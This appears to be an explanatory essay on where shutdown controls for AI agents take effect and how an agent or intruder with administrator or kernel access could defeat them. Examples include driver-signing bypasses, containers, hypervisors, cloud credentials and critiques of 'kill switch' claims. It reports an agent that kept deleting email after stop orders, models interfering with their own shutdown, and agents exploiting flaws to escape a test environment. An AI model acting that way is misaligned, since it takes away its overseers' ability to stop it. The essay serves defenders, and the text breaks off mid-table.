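Each restriction transfers authority from the administrator to something else. The kernel enforces the restriction while the machine runs, the boot settings determine whether enforcement begins, and a signing key often determines the exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder raise a chain of questions about who can change the rule about who can change the rule. Under these restrictions, that chain includes a change that O'Hara, the administrator, cannot make but somebody else still can.

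Restarts are a weak point because people sometimes configure a machine too strictly to fix while it is running, so designers have to leave a way to undo the settings at restart. Designers protect this recovery method by putting it where software cannot reach it. In April 2026, for example, Microsoft introduced a rule that limits which drivers (code the kernel loads to operate a device or provide some system function) the Windows kernel accepts. Microsoft must have certified the driver or placed it on a list of reputable older ones. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, the rule is stored in a signed file on the boot partition, and switching it off involves changing a firmware setting by hand, so malicious software with administrator rights cannot do it.

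Windows enforces the rule only after monitoring a computer for 100 hours of use and at least three restarts (two on servers). It starts counting again whenever it detects a driver that the rule would have blocked, so it never enforces the rule on a computer that regularly loads an old driver of this kind.

A hostile restart is also risky for the agent because it ends the agent's own processes, which must already be set up to start again, and because operators tend to notice when a server goes down. ESET, a Slovak security company, finds that criminals rarely restart Windows into a reduced mode in which most security software does not load, because the restart is easy to notice and may go wrong on a machine they don't know well. Secure boot, covered in a later section, makes a restart even less useful by checking what the machine loads.

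### Microsoft's security boundaries

Kernel flaws are the other weak point, and how long a known flaw goes unfixed depends on the maker of the operating system. Under its servicing criteria, Microsoft generally promises a fix only if a flaw is severe enough and breaks a security boundary or feature on a published list. The current list still excludes the boundary between an administrator and the main Windows kernel, since Microsoft promises to protect that kernel only from "non-administrative" processes.

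The criteria treat several of the protections described above in the same way. Microsoft lists protected processes among the features it does not promise to repair. Their stated goal is only to prevent interference by non-administrative programs, although in practice the kernel stops administrators too. Microsoft promises to repair bypasses of its application control feature, which restricts which programs may run, but not bypasses that require administrative rights. Microsoft's shielded virtual machines, which are meant to protect a customer's data from the staff who run the servers, depend on protected processes and on keeping administrators out of the kernel. Because Microsoft does not repair flaws in either of these protections by default, it does not do so for shielded virtual machines either.

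Landau, writing for the security company Elastic, points out that Microsoft does not promise to secure the boundary between administrator and kernel, yet defends it with driver signing, secure boot and a blocklist of flawed drivers. The two positions can be reconciled, since a company may want to make attacks harder without promising to fix every flaw. But someone designing a shutdown control that depends on this boundary needs that promise, because without it a publicly known bypass could remain open for months with no fix due.

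Microsoft makes some promises that hold against administrators. The exception in its criteria applies only to the main kernel. Newer versions of Windows can also run a second, much smaller kernel, the Secure Kernel, which a hypervisor keeps separate. Microsoft promises to fix flaws that let outside code access memory the Secure Kernel protects. In May 2026 it added a promise that an attacker with administrator rights cannot export certain encryption keys held there. These promises cover secrecy and tampering, but they don't guarantee that a program will keep running, and an administrator can still restart the machine.

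### Administrator protection

A newer Windows feature, Administrator protection, applies to an earlier step, when a program with ordinary rights acquires administrator rights, so it does not change this policy.

Since Windows Vista, most of an administrator's programs have run with limited rights, and User Account Control asks for confirmation before a program gets full rights. Both kinds of program run under the same account and share its files and settings, so a limited program can tamper with things that a fully privileged one will later use. Windows 7 weakened this protection by letting some Microsoft programs gain full rights without asking. Microsoft long ago stopped treating User Account Control as a security boundary, and Project Zero, Google's security research team, counts 81 ways to bypass it in a public catalogue.

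Administrator protection separates the user's everyday account from the administrator account. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), the user must confirm with a face, fingerprint or PIN whenever any program needs full rights. Windows then runs the program under a hidden administrator account whose rights expire when the program ends.

On Microsoft's security blog, spoofy (2025) wrote in *Evolving the Windows User Model* that the feature's main aim was to create "a strong security boundary" between ordinary and elevated programs. Microsoft promised in its announcement to fix any reported security bugs. At Microsoft's invitation, a Project Zero researcher examined a preview and found nine ways to gain full rights silently, all of which Microsoft fixed. Microsoft switched the feature off in December 2025 because of a compatibility problem. It patched another flaw in June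 2026, according to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026061157* (2026).

When the feature returned that August, Microsoft had changed its wording. The release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), state that the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary". It is off by default and remains so in the next annual release, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026).

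The feature is still useful against an agent on somebody's PC, because the agent should not be able to gain administrator rights without a person's approval. But the person may approve the wrong thing. Project Zero notes that the program named in the prompt does not necessarily reveal what will be done with the rights. Once approved, the program is a full administrator, and the feature does not change the boundary between administrator and kernel. The feature does not yet work on Windows Server or Microsoft's cloud desktops, so it cannot help with agents there.

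The same August update included a preview of agent identifiers for processes, which may matter more for stopping agents. Authorised software can attach an identifier to a process, and Windows protects the identifier and copies it to every process that the first one starts. A shutdown control could use these identifiers to find all of an agent's processes on one machine, including any that the agent has renamed. An agent with kernel access could presumably remove the identifiers.

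### Security software under daily attack

The best evidence on how well these restrictions work comes from endpoint protection, the software companies use to detect and stop attacks on their computers. Its makers design it to keep running even if a hostile administrator tries to shut it down. Ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, try to disable it in most modern intrusions. According to ESET, a gang typically gains high privileges, disables the protection, and then starts encrypting.

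ESET tracks almost 90 tools that criminals actively use against security products. Of these, 54 exploit flaws in a total of 35 legitimate, signed drivers. Another 15 are freely available programs, such as those for removing hidden malware, that criminals have repurposed. Only seven are scripts. The simplest scripts use administrative commands built into Windows, and ESET associates them mainly with unskilled attackers.

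These numbers show that the restrictions have some effect, though they can also be read as evidence of defeat. If administrator rights were enough, criminals would have little reason to buy or build anything else. Monzani and colleagues ask why malware that already has administrator rights would load a driver. They answer that Windows forbids even administrators to modify some processes, and only the kernel can override this.

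An administrator can get into the kernel with little effort or money. A driver's signature shows who made it and that it has not changed since, but not that it is free of mistakes, and some drivers will perform powerful actions for any program that requests them. An administrator can install an old, flawed version of such a driver, and the kernel trusts it completely. Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable driver". The kernel flaw that an attacker needs therefore does not have to be in Windows, or even on the victim's machine beforehand. In the ransomware intrusions that ESET has observed, attackers most commonly make small changes to code that anyone can download. Published prices for ready-made tools have ranged from hundreds to thousands of dollars. One criminal group's tool lists more than 300 security-product drivers that it can disable, according to MS-ISAC (2026),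 a centre that shares threat information with US state and local governments.

A smaller but growing group of tools cuts the security product off from its maker's servers or makes it hang, without tampering with the kernel. Neither a signature check nor a protected process prevents this on its own.

Giret (2026), in *Microsoft Will Soon Enable Memory Integrity Protection on Eligible Windows 11 PCs*, reports that Microsoft is also extending memory integrity, which uses a hypervisor to stop attackers from altering the kernel's code. Symantec argues that this misses the most common attacks on security products, because those change only the kernel's data, such as its record of which processes to protect. Symantec sells a competing defence, but its point follows from how memory integrity works.

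### What blocklists have achieved

Microsoft maintains a blocklist of drivers with known flaws, and recent versions of Windows won't load them. Tools that depend on a listed driver therefore fail, which is why ESET considers blocking necessary. But Symantec finds that the updated list reaches companies' computers days, or more often weeks, after a flawed driver is discovered, and that it covers only some of the known flawed drivers at any time. Microsoft cannot block every suspicious driver because businesses rely on many of them.

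Attackers also need only one driver that works. If a blocklist had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of the 35 drivers in ESET's count, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all 35 would be 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5 per cent. Few attackers have all 35, but ESET has seen one gang bring dozens of tools to a single intrusion and try them until one succeeded.

Signature checks have failed in other ways. ESET cites a 2025 finding by the security company Check Point that attackers had made more than 2,500 variants of one flawed driver without invalidating its signature. In 2026, another security company, Huntress, investigated an intrusion in which Windows had loaded a driver whose certificate had expired and been revoked.

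Researchers are also still finding flawed drivers. Monzani and colleagues built a test environment that records what drivers do inside the kernel, and ran 8,779 malware samples that load 773 signed drivers. They flagged suspicious behaviour in 48 drivers and confirmed by hand that seven had previously unreported flaws, so no blocklist could have included those seven.

Microsoft's April 2026 driver rule should reduce the supply of exploitable drivers because it ends default trust in a category of older signatures. ESET's count predates the rule, so it doesn't measure the rule's effect. Certified drivers can also have flaws, and the list of older drivers still allowed may include flawed ones.

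None of these sources measures how often endpoint protection survives an attack. ESET counts the tools in use, not the intrusions in which they failed. Incident reports are also less likely to include attacks that a protected process defeated than attacks that succeeded.

### What the restrictions are worth against an agent

A strict SELinux policy with lockdown will keep the watchdog running even if the purchasing agent has root, as long as the agent can't find a way into the kernel or restart the machine with different settings. Hiding or duplicating the watchdog could not achieve this. The same policy can help keep the agent stopped by preventing it from writing to the files that the machine reads at start-up. An operator has to do little more than write and test the policy.

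An operator can also make both conditions more likely to hold. An agent that buys office supplies does not need to load drivers or restart a server, so the operator can withhold both powers from its account and from every program it can reach. Kernel flaws are harder to rule out because an operator cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in July 2026.

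The restrictions still delay an agent that has a kernel flaw to exploit, and they give defenders a warning. The agent has to find the flaw and make it work, and its failed attempts leave traces because SELinux normally records the actions it denies and Windows logs the drivers it blocks. The warning may come very late, since ESET describes attackers who try to load a driver as typically seconds away from encrypting the victim's files and ready to try another tool if the first fails. An alert at that stage is useful only if it has already left the machine and a person or automatic system can stop the machine from outside before the next attempt.

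## Moving the control to another process, virtual machine or computer

SELinux, kernel lockdown and protected processes all leave the shutdown control on the machine it has to stop, where a single kernel flaw can defeat these protections. An operator can instead move the control somewhere the agent's access rights don't apply. How well a placement protects the control depends on who can still alter or bypass it with the access they have.

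A shutdown control's strength depends on where the stop takes effect, which may be far from the button. If a button on a manager's phone sends a message to a program on the agent's server, an opponent with administrative access to that server can defeat the control by altering the program, without touching the phone.

### Asking the agent to stop

A control is weakest when it is an instruction in the conversation that the AI model reads. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, when it suddenly began deleting her email in bulk (Krebs on Security, 2026). Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation,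 replacing earlier messages with a shorter summary that left out her instruction.

Yue used her phone to try to stop the agent. A screenshot posted by Willison (2026) shows that she typed three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, while the agent carried on. She then ran to the Mac mini, the desktop computer running the agent. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host". These accounts and the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), rely on Yue's own posts.

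Yue's phone was a separate computer, but her messages could work only if the model read and obeyed them. One of the agent's commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". A loop like that can run for a long time without calling the model, so the model may not have seen her messages in time, or it may have read them and carried on. Her messages failed even though nothing suggests that the agent was trying to avoid shutdown.

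Instructions are also unreliable when someone is working against them. Microsoft's *Securing MCP: A Control Plane for Agent Tool Execution* describes an internal test with 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile, in which the only protection was telling the model to follow safety rules. More than a quarter of the hostile prompts succeeded, and Microsoft concludes that nobody should treat instruction-following as a security boundary. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that some models interfered with their own shutdown. However, Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that clearer instructions eliminated this interference when other researchers tested three leading models.

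### Checks inside the agent's process

A more dependable control catches the stop message before it reaches the model. OpenClaw has such a check, and its release notes from just after the incident list many new phrases that trigger the check. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* includes all three of Yue's messages among these phrases, so the software that runs the agent, not the model, now acts on them.

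The phrase has to be the whole message. If a user adds an explanation, the software treats the message as ordinary chat and, by default, passes it to the model at the next pause in the task. According to the documentation, users should ask the agent to end some background processes, so that part of the control still depends on the agent acting on a message.

Microsoft (2026) lists an automated kill switch among the features of its Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft's developer blog describes the toolkit as adding controls such as rogue-agent detection "in the same process" as the agent.

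A check in this position doesn't depend on the model's memory or cooperation, and it can examine an action before the agent takes it, as Schneider's monitor does. But the check and the agent share an account and often process memory. Even without administrative rights, an agent that can run commands under that account may be able to edit the check's settings or start another process that the check doesn't monitor.

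An intruder may not need to log in to the machine. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. According to Krebs on Security, O'Reilly warned that anyone who reached a misconfigured page could read every credential the agent used, filter messages and change the replies its owner saw. The intruder could presumably discard the owner's stop message and send back a false confirmation.

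### Separate processes and containers

Killing the processes worked for Yue because the Mac's kernel terminated them regardless of what the model was doing. An operator can prepare for such a shutdown by running the control as a separate process under its own account, like the watchdog that guards the purchasing agent. An agent with ordinary rights can't interfere with either one, but an administrator can, because the shared kernel carries out an administrator's commands.

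A control in a separate process must also be able to identify everything it needs to stop, because an agent may already have passed tasks to other agents or given them its keys. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critique of risk guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, states, "Killing the parent does not recall the children." Moving the control further from the agent does not solve this problem, although stopping a whole machine stops all the child agents running on it.

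A container separates the agent from the control on the same machine. The agent runs inside the container, and the control runs outside it on the host, the system that runs the container. Linux can give the container its own files, process list and set of user numbers, called a user namespace. Linux recognises root by the user number 0. According to the Linux manual's *user_namespaces(7)*, a process can have number 0 inside a user namespace and an ordinary number outside it, with full privileges for operations inside and none for operations outside.

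If the purchasing agent becomes root in its container, it can read every file, end every process and install any program there. But the watchdog runs on the host, so it does not appear in the agent's list of processes. If the agent still finds a way to address the watchdog, the kernel checks the agent's user ID on the host, perhaps 100,000, which carries no special rights. The host's administrator has user ID 0 there and can alter the watchdog, enter the container or delete both.

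Not every container is this well separated. In many default configurations, root has user ID 0 both inside the container and on the host, and root in the container is limited only by its missing capabilities and restricted view of the system. Operators also connect containers deliberately. OpenClaw's February release blocked a setting that let an agent's container join another container's network, but users can re-enable it with an option whose name begins with "dangerously". A kernel flaw can defeat even a carefully configured container.

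### Hypervisors

A hypervisor can stop even an agent that has taken over its virtual machine's kernel. The hypervisor controls which physical memory the virtual machine may use, and the processor enforces this limit even against that kernel. The processor also returns control to the hypervisor at intervals and whenever the virtual machine attempts certain operations. The hypervisor can then stop the agent by not resuming the virtual machine, and root access inside the virtual machine cannot prevent this.

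Most hypervisors also offer a graceful shutdown, which sends a request to the operating system inside the virtual machine, much as SIGTERM requests that a program exit. An administrator of the virtual machine can ignore that request, so a stop button that relies on it is a weak control even though it is outside the virtual machine.

The two sides still share the hypervisor, including the simulated disks and network cards that connect the virtual machine to the outside world. Flaws in hypervisor code have sometimes let software escape from a virtual machine. These flaws are probably harder to find than kernel flaws, because a hypervisor usually has fewer interfaces to attack. An intruder may find it easier to take over the account that manages the hypervisor.

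James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many users of the agent OpenClaw install it on personal devices without first isolating it, for example in a virtual machine on a separate network.

### Cloud accounts and model suppliers

When a company rents a virtual machine, the cloud provider runs the hypervisor. The company starts and stops its machines through the provider's online control system, which checks the cloud credentials of whoever sends the request, so root access on the rented server gives no authority over that system.

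A program on the server may need cloud credentials for ordinary work, such as reading stored files, and cloud providers commonly supply them to the server automatically. An agent with root access can use any credentials the server receives. If these allow it to start servers, it can launch a copy of itself before anyone stops the original. The operator therefore has to limit what the credentials allow, as well as the agent's rights on the server.

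The provider can also suspend the customer's entire account, and the customer's administrators cannot reverse the suspension. A rented machine is unusual because an outsider can stop it even if the customer objects.

Many agents also depend on a model that runs on another company's servers. If the supplier cuts off a customer's access, the agent loses that model, whatever rights it has on its own machine. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI to build the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their powerful systems. Penalties would reach up to $20 million a day.

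A supplier can withdraw only its own models, though. OpenClaw lets users list backup models, and its February release made the software keep trying models on that list when the main one was unavailable. This is useful during an outage, but it could also keep an agent running after one supplier has cut it off. If the agent uses a model that its owner has downloaded, no supplier can cut it off.

### A second machine with its own accounts

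The control can also run on a second computer that shares no accounts with the first. To stop the first computer, the second must control something the first cannot work without. If it only logs in to the first computer and kills the agent's processes, it still relies on that computer's kernel, and an administrator there can block the login.

The company could move the purchasing agent's payment gateway and bank credentials to the second machine. The agent would send its orders there, and the gateway would check each one against the $100 limit and refuse all of them once somebody pressed stop. With root on its own server, the agent could send any request but could not make the gateway pay for a refused order. This control would stop the agent's spending, but the agent could still email suppliers or copy files. To switch off the whole server, the second machine would need authority over the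 hypervisor, the cloud account or equipment such as a management controller.

Separate hardware offers little protection if both machines trust the same login system. Companies often keep their accounts in a central directory, which each computer uses to identify users and check whether they are administrators. Someone who controls the directory can reset passwords or make any account an administrator on every computer that trusts it. An intruder with those rights can log in to the second machine instead of having to break into it.

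Suppose an intruder has a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing the administrator password for each machine. If the passwords are different and the thefts are independent, the chance of the intruder stealing both in a year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If both machines use the same password, the chance is 5 per cent, and the second machine adds no protection against this kind of theft.

In practice, stealing access to one machine usually makes it easier to steal access to the other. One employee may administer both machines from the same laptop, or keep the second machine's password in a file on the first. Password-reset messages for the second machine may go to a company mailbox that the intruder can read. Many companies also have a central tool that installs software on all their computers, and whoever controls that tool is in effect an administrator of all of them. The July 2026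 containment failure at OpenAI went through infrastructure that both sides of the boundary shared. OpenAI has since built controls intended to keep any single compromise from giving access to the internet or other internal networks.

### The same button in seven places

The table assumes that the second machine controls something the agent needs, and that the intruder has the administrator password for the operating system whose kernel runs the agent. "Where it runs" means inside the container or virtual machine, if there is one.

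| Where the stop takes effect | Stops a program with ordinary rights? | Stops a program that becomes administrator where it runs? | Stops the intruder? | Stops the owner? | What still joins the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Only if the model complies | Only if the model complies | No | No | The model |
| The agent's process | Often | No | No | No | Memory, files and account |
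| A separate process | Yes | No | No | No | The kernel |
| The host of the agent's container | Yes | Yes, without a kernel flaw | No | No | The kernel |
| The hypervisor | Yes | Yes, without a hypervisor flaw | Yes, without a hypervisor flaw or its management password | No | The hypervisor and its management login |
| The cloud provider's control system | Yes | Yes, if the server's cloud credentials are narrow | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the provider acts | Cloud credentials |
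| A second machine with its own accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if they own both machines | The network and the staff |

Suppose the finance manager has a stop button on their phone and sees the purchasing agent ordering hundreds of office chairs. The agent has ordinary rights.

If the button sends a chat message, the agent may read it after the next order, or not at all. If the button triggers a check in the agent's process, the current task ends, but a background process that the agent started earlier may keep ordering. A separate control process can kill everything that runs under the agent's account, including the background process. The host, the hypervisor and the cloud provider can also stop everything the agent is running, though pausing a virtual machine stops any other work on it. The payment gateway on the second machine blocks further payments but leaves the agent running. A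 separate process is therefore enough if the agent keeps its ordinary rights, and it costs much less than a second machine. Placing the control further from the agent mostly helps if the agent gains more rights.

Suppose an intruder has stolen the login for the company's main administrator account and wants the orders to continue. The stolen login works on every server, on the company's own hypervisor and, through the shared login system, in its cloud account. The intruder can delete the chat message, change the check or end the control process. They can also log in to the host and change or end a control that runs outside the container. On the hypervisor or in the cloud, they can remove the finance manager's permission to stop the machine, or start it again afterwards. The cloud provider's staff could still suspend the company's account, but they would first have to work out which of two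 people with valid credentials represents the company.

A payment gateway on a second machine fails just as quickly if that machine accepts the company's login. If the machine has its own accounts, administrators and recovery process, the intruder cannot change the gateway's rules or release the bank credentials, but can still use the company's network equipment to block the signal from the phone. A gateway that pays until it receives a stop order would then keep making payments.

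## How names and test results overstate protection

Names for shutdown controls often suggest more protection than the design provides. For example, a finance manager's stop button looks the same whether it sends the agent a chat message or uses a second machine to block the agent's payments, so the product's name should make clear to buyers which it does.

Names overstate protection in three ways. Some refer to a deeper layer than the one where the control works. "Kernel" and "hardware" suggest something an administrator can't easily change, yet companies use both words for controls that depend on rewritable software. Other names, such as "kill switch" and "tamper-proof", imply an outcome without indicating how often it happens. Finally, almost all names don't indicate what the control protects against, so one that handles crashes well can have the same name as one that resists an intruder.

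Test results can mislead in similar ways. A result of "no successful escapes" applies only to the opponents the testers tried and to what they counted as an escape.

### VPN kill switches

The best measurements come from virtual private networks (VPNs), because testers have examined the "kill switches" of many products over several years. A VPN sends a device's internet traffic through an encrypted connection, called a tunnel, to the VPN company's server, so the user's internet provider can't see which sites they visit. If the tunnel breaks, the device may send traffic outside it. The kill switch is supposed to block all traffic until the tunnel returns. This shutdown control for a network connection should be fail-closed, meaning that a missing or broken control stops the system.

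In 2018, researchers cut the tunnels of dozens of commercial VPN services and checked whether traffic still got out. Twenty-five products leaked, 58 per cent of those to which the test applied. The researchers waited only three minutes for each product to fail, so they probably missed some leaks. Five well-known products that leaked did have a kill switch, but it was off by default or covered only an application chosen by the user. NordVPN's Mac version, for instance, could close a selected application when the tunnel failed, but it didn't block the computer's other traffic, as most users would have expected a kill switch to do.

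Default settings explain only some of the failures. Tests of 80 VPN services in 2021 found that 26 leaked when the tunnel failed. Eight leaked only the lookups that turn a site's name into an address, while 18 leaked other traffic too. The testers also tried 39 in their most secure settings. Ten still leaked, six of them with the kill switch on.

In all of these tests, the testers simulated an accidental loss of connection, which every kill switch should handle. None of them attacked the VPN software, and a hostile administrator would be much harder to resist. Some users also face a government or internet provider that can deliberately break a tunnel by blocking its traffic, so a product designed for unreliable Wi-Fi may fail the people who most need it.

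### What counts as a leak

*Our VPN Security Tests* (MacRae, 2026) explains how the product-testing site RTINGS examines VPN kill switches, and reprints a report by Cédrik Lussier on its tests from April 2025. The testers end the VPN's processes, unplug the network cable and restart the computer. They record the traffic on a second computer so they don't have to trust what the VPN app reports.

Of the 20 services in the 2025 tests, only Perfect Privacy never leaked. Five passed all the tests other than restarts. Restarts can cause leaks because Windows connects to the network before the VPN app starts, leaving traffic briefly unblocked. The traffic RTINGS saw during restarts went only to Microsoft, but a download that resumes automatically could also leak then.

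A reviewer could therefore report a pass rate of 5 per cent or 25 per cent from the same tests. Results also depend on what counts as a leak. In 2025, RTINGS counted any traffic outside the tunnel, even a request to find the VPN company's own server. By April 2026, it had stopped counting traffic that a VPN needs to reconnect, so a service could go from failing to passing without any change to its software.

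The stricter definition suits someone who has to hide that they use a VPN at all, while the newer one is enough for someone who only wants to hide which sites they visit. A company that advertises a passed kill switch test may be using either definition.

RTINGS also found a more reliable design. On a Linux computer, the testers set firewall rules that blocked all traffic outside the VPN. They used IPVanish, which had leaked the most on Windows, and nothing leaked during a restart. The kernel applies firewall rules whether or not the VPN app is running, but root can rewrite them. The result supports the claim that this control fails closed during accidents, and doesn't show whether it resists an intruder with root.

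### Android's "Block connections without VPN" setting

Android has a setting called "Block connections without VPN". The operating system enforces it, so it should work even if the VPN app crashes, and the name suggests that nothing can get past it.

However, according to Mullvad's *Another way to leak traffic on Android has been discovered* (2026), a malicious app can get round the setting without any special permission. Android lets apps have the phone's Wi-Fi or mobile chip send short messages at intervals to keep a connection open. The chip sends these messages below the point where Android checks that traffic is going through the VPN, so each one exposes the phone's real internet address.

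Šupuk (2026), in *Android NAT-T Keepalive Offload Bypasses VPN Lockdown*, recorded such messages leaving a Pixel phone every ten seconds while the setting was on. Šupuk objects partly to the setting's name because it creates a "user-visible expectation" that an app's traffic will not leave outside the VPN. The messages have a fixed format, so an app presumably can't use them to send out a file, but they could still expose a user who is hiding their location. Šupuk reported the flaw to Google and, according to Mullvad, says the report was closed without action.

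The setting can block only the connections that Android's check detects. It works at a deeper layer than a VPN app, but the network chip works at an even deeper one.

VPN apps also fall short of their promises in areas other than kill switches. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that many of 281 popular Android VPN apps failed at basic security and that some leaked user data.

### A camera light in the hardware

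In 2008, a US school district gave its students MacBooks with software that let officials take pictures through the built-in cameras. Over 18 months, officials captured more than 30,000 images. The first sign was the green light beside the camera, which came on briefly each time they took a picture.

The light worked properly in that case, and many people believed it always would. According to AppleInsider's *Researchers find way to activate iSight cameras without alerting users*, Apple had designed the camera with a "hardware interlock" between the image sensor and the light. Even people who spied on others through their webcams seem to have thought the light was reliable. On a forum where they exchanged advice, several members told a newcomer that nobody could turn it off, and one said it was part of the hardware.

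Brocker and Checkoway (2014) showed in *iSeeYou* that, on Macs made until roughly 2008, an ordinary program could turn off the webcam's indicator light while the camera was running. A small controller chip in the camera sent one signal to both the image sensor's standby input and the light, so the light went out when the controller put the sensor on standby and came on when it woke the sensor.

The wiring worked as Apple had designed it, but the sensor also had a setting that made it ignore the standby signal. After changing that setting, the controller could send the standby signal to turn off the light while the sensor kept recording. The controller's firmware controlled the setting, and any unrestricted program on the Mac could replace that firmware without root access.

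The camera's light was wired to a signal, not to the camera itself as users assumed. The term "hardware interlock" accurately described that one connection, but the promise that the camera could not record with the light off also depended on firmware that almost anyone could rewrite.

Brocker and Checkoway were much more careful about what their own remedies could do. They assessed each one separately against an ordinary program and against root:

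| Defence | Can existing computers use it? | Stops an ordinary program from rewriting the firmware? | Stops root? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New camera hardware | No | Yes | Yes |
| New camera firmware | Yes | No | No |
| Apple's App Sandbox | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| iSightDefender | Yes | Yes | No |

New firmware does not help because the controller chip accepts replacement firmware no matter what it is already running. The App Sandbox limits which devices an app can use, but only if the app's developer opts in, and the developer of a malicious app has no reason to. Brocker and Checkoway wrote iSightDefender, an addition to the Mac's kernel that refuses requests to replace the firmware.

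iSightDefender's developers wrote that malicious software with root could replace or modify kernel code and so, in theory, bypass any defence in the kernel, though a company might well have advertised the tool as a tamper-proof camera lock. They also limited their findings to the first generation of built-in cameras. For new designs, they suggested using one signal to switch on both the light and the sensor's power supply, since no setting can make a sensor record without power.

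### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) presents a program whose name both refers to a deeper layer and promises an outcome. The program decides whether an AI agent may carry out each important action, and is meant to keep authority over an agent that may be working against its operator.

The program runs as a separate process in user space, like the watchdog that guards the purchasing agent, and is not part of an operating system's kernel. Dobrin and Chmiel probably meant "kernel" in the computer security sense, the small core of a system that enforces its access rules. But a buyer who knows only the operating-system meaning would overestimate how hard the program is to change.

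In a test of the program, a self-modifying AI agent built to escape its controls attempted 1,000 changes to its own system. The program refused all 704 changes that targeted protected components.

This is good evidence that the program can restrain an agent that has no rights over it. The agent kept trying to remove its restrictions, and it could have reached a check inside its own process. The result also supports putting controls in a separate process in general.

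How much evidence 704 failed attempts provide depends on how the testers chose them. If each attempt had an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)⁷⁰⁴, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0042. The test would then rule out a success rate above roughly 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But an opponent's attempts are not independent draws from a fixed set. If an untried method would work, the agent could succeed with it every time. Dobrin and Chmiel accept this and describe the result as evidence about the attacks they tested, not proof that the program resists every attack.

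The result can't be extended to an administrator of the host on which the agent runs. Dobrin and Chmiel openly assume that the host is trustworthy and that the agent can't get at the operator's signing key, and they tested neither assumption. Both are reasonable for a program that is one part of a larger system. But an agent that gains root on the host, as OpenAI's agents did on a machine beneath their testing environment, breaks the first assumption and may break the second if the key is stored there. If the safety program runs on that host, root can stop or change it like any other process.

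The test included no attempts by anyone with full administrative access, so it provides no estimate of how often such an opponent would succeed. Dobrin and Chmiel say they had not yet commissioned outside experts to attack a live installation, and they call this the right next step. Currently, the program is "unfireable" only by an agent with limited rights, and the host's administrator can still fire it.

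### Agent Kill Switch

Salesforce's MuleSoft business developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, according to Axios. The company promises, "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it."

An agent whose credentials are blocked can keep running, unlike a process killed with SIGKILL, and it can still use anything that requires no credentials or accepts credentials that the product doesn't manage. For many purposes, blocking credentials may still be better than killing the process. If servers elsewhere check the credentials, someone with root access to the agent's machine cannot restore them, and every copy of the agent that relies on them loses access.

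Unlike the name, the company's promise mentions an opponent, an agent that tries to evade the order. It doesn't specify what rights that agent has, and whether the order "holds" could depend on them. An agent with root on its own machine might be unable to do anything about a blocked credential, but one that had taken over the account from which operators issue kill orders could presumably cancel the order.

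### KILLBENCH

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, use "kill switch" for something very different: text that an agent has to read. Suppose someone sends an agent to collect all the personal details of the staff listed on a university's website. The university has no access to the agent or the machine it runs on, but it can put text on its web pages that is meant to make the agent's model stop. The KILLBENCH benchmark measures how often this works.

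The stop takes effect in the conversation, as Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw were supposed to, so it works only if the model complies. The researchers tried four kinds of text on agents carrying out 550 harmful requests. The most effective text stopped 98.11 per cent of attempts with one model in one set-up, but averaged 47.1 per cent across all 13 combinations of model and set-up.

The average leaves out requests that the model refused without the text. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests by itself, and the text then stops 30 of the remaining 60, the score is 50 per cent, although the text stopped only 30 of the 100. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the text, but a reader could easily mistake the score for the share of all attacks that the text stopped.

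Lee and colleagues also placed the text where the agent was certain to receive it, so they describe their results as an upper limit. On a real website, an agent might skip the page or shorten it before the model reads it. If only half of the agents received the text, an average of 47.1 per cent would fall to about 24 per cent.

The person running the agent can weaken the control without any administrator access. When the researchers told agents in advance to ignore such text, the score of the most effective text fell to 16.4 per cent. Someone who controls the agent's software could presumably also delete the text before it reached the model.

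The texts also stopped harmless agents. In tests with GPT-5.2, agents completed 78.66 per cent of legitimate tasks when the pages contained no such text, and 22 per cent when they contained the most effective one. A blunter text that ordered the agent to stop reduced the completion rate to 0.8 per cent. A high score therefore doesn't show that a text can stop malicious agents without also stopping useful ones.

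Lee and colleagues report all of these limits and call the texts initial baselines, not ready-to-use defences. But someone who knows only the phrase "AI kill switch" and the 98 per cent figure would have no reason to suspect that these limits exist.

### What an accurate claim states

To judge a shutdown control, a buyer or regulator needs to know five things:

1. which opponent the control is meant to stop, and what rights that opponent has;
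2. the layer at which the stop takes effect;
3. who holds the keys or accounts that can change or cancel it;
4. what the system does if the control is missing or broken;
5. what the testers tried, and what they counted as a failure.

The company with the purchasing agent could call either of its controls, the watchdog or the payment gateway on a second machine, a "tamper-proof kill switch". Suppose that its staff have run 20 drills on each, and that outside testers with root on the agent's server have spent a week attacking the gateway. Accurate claims would look quite different:

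| | Watchdog on the agent's server | Payment gateway on a second machine |
|---|---|---|
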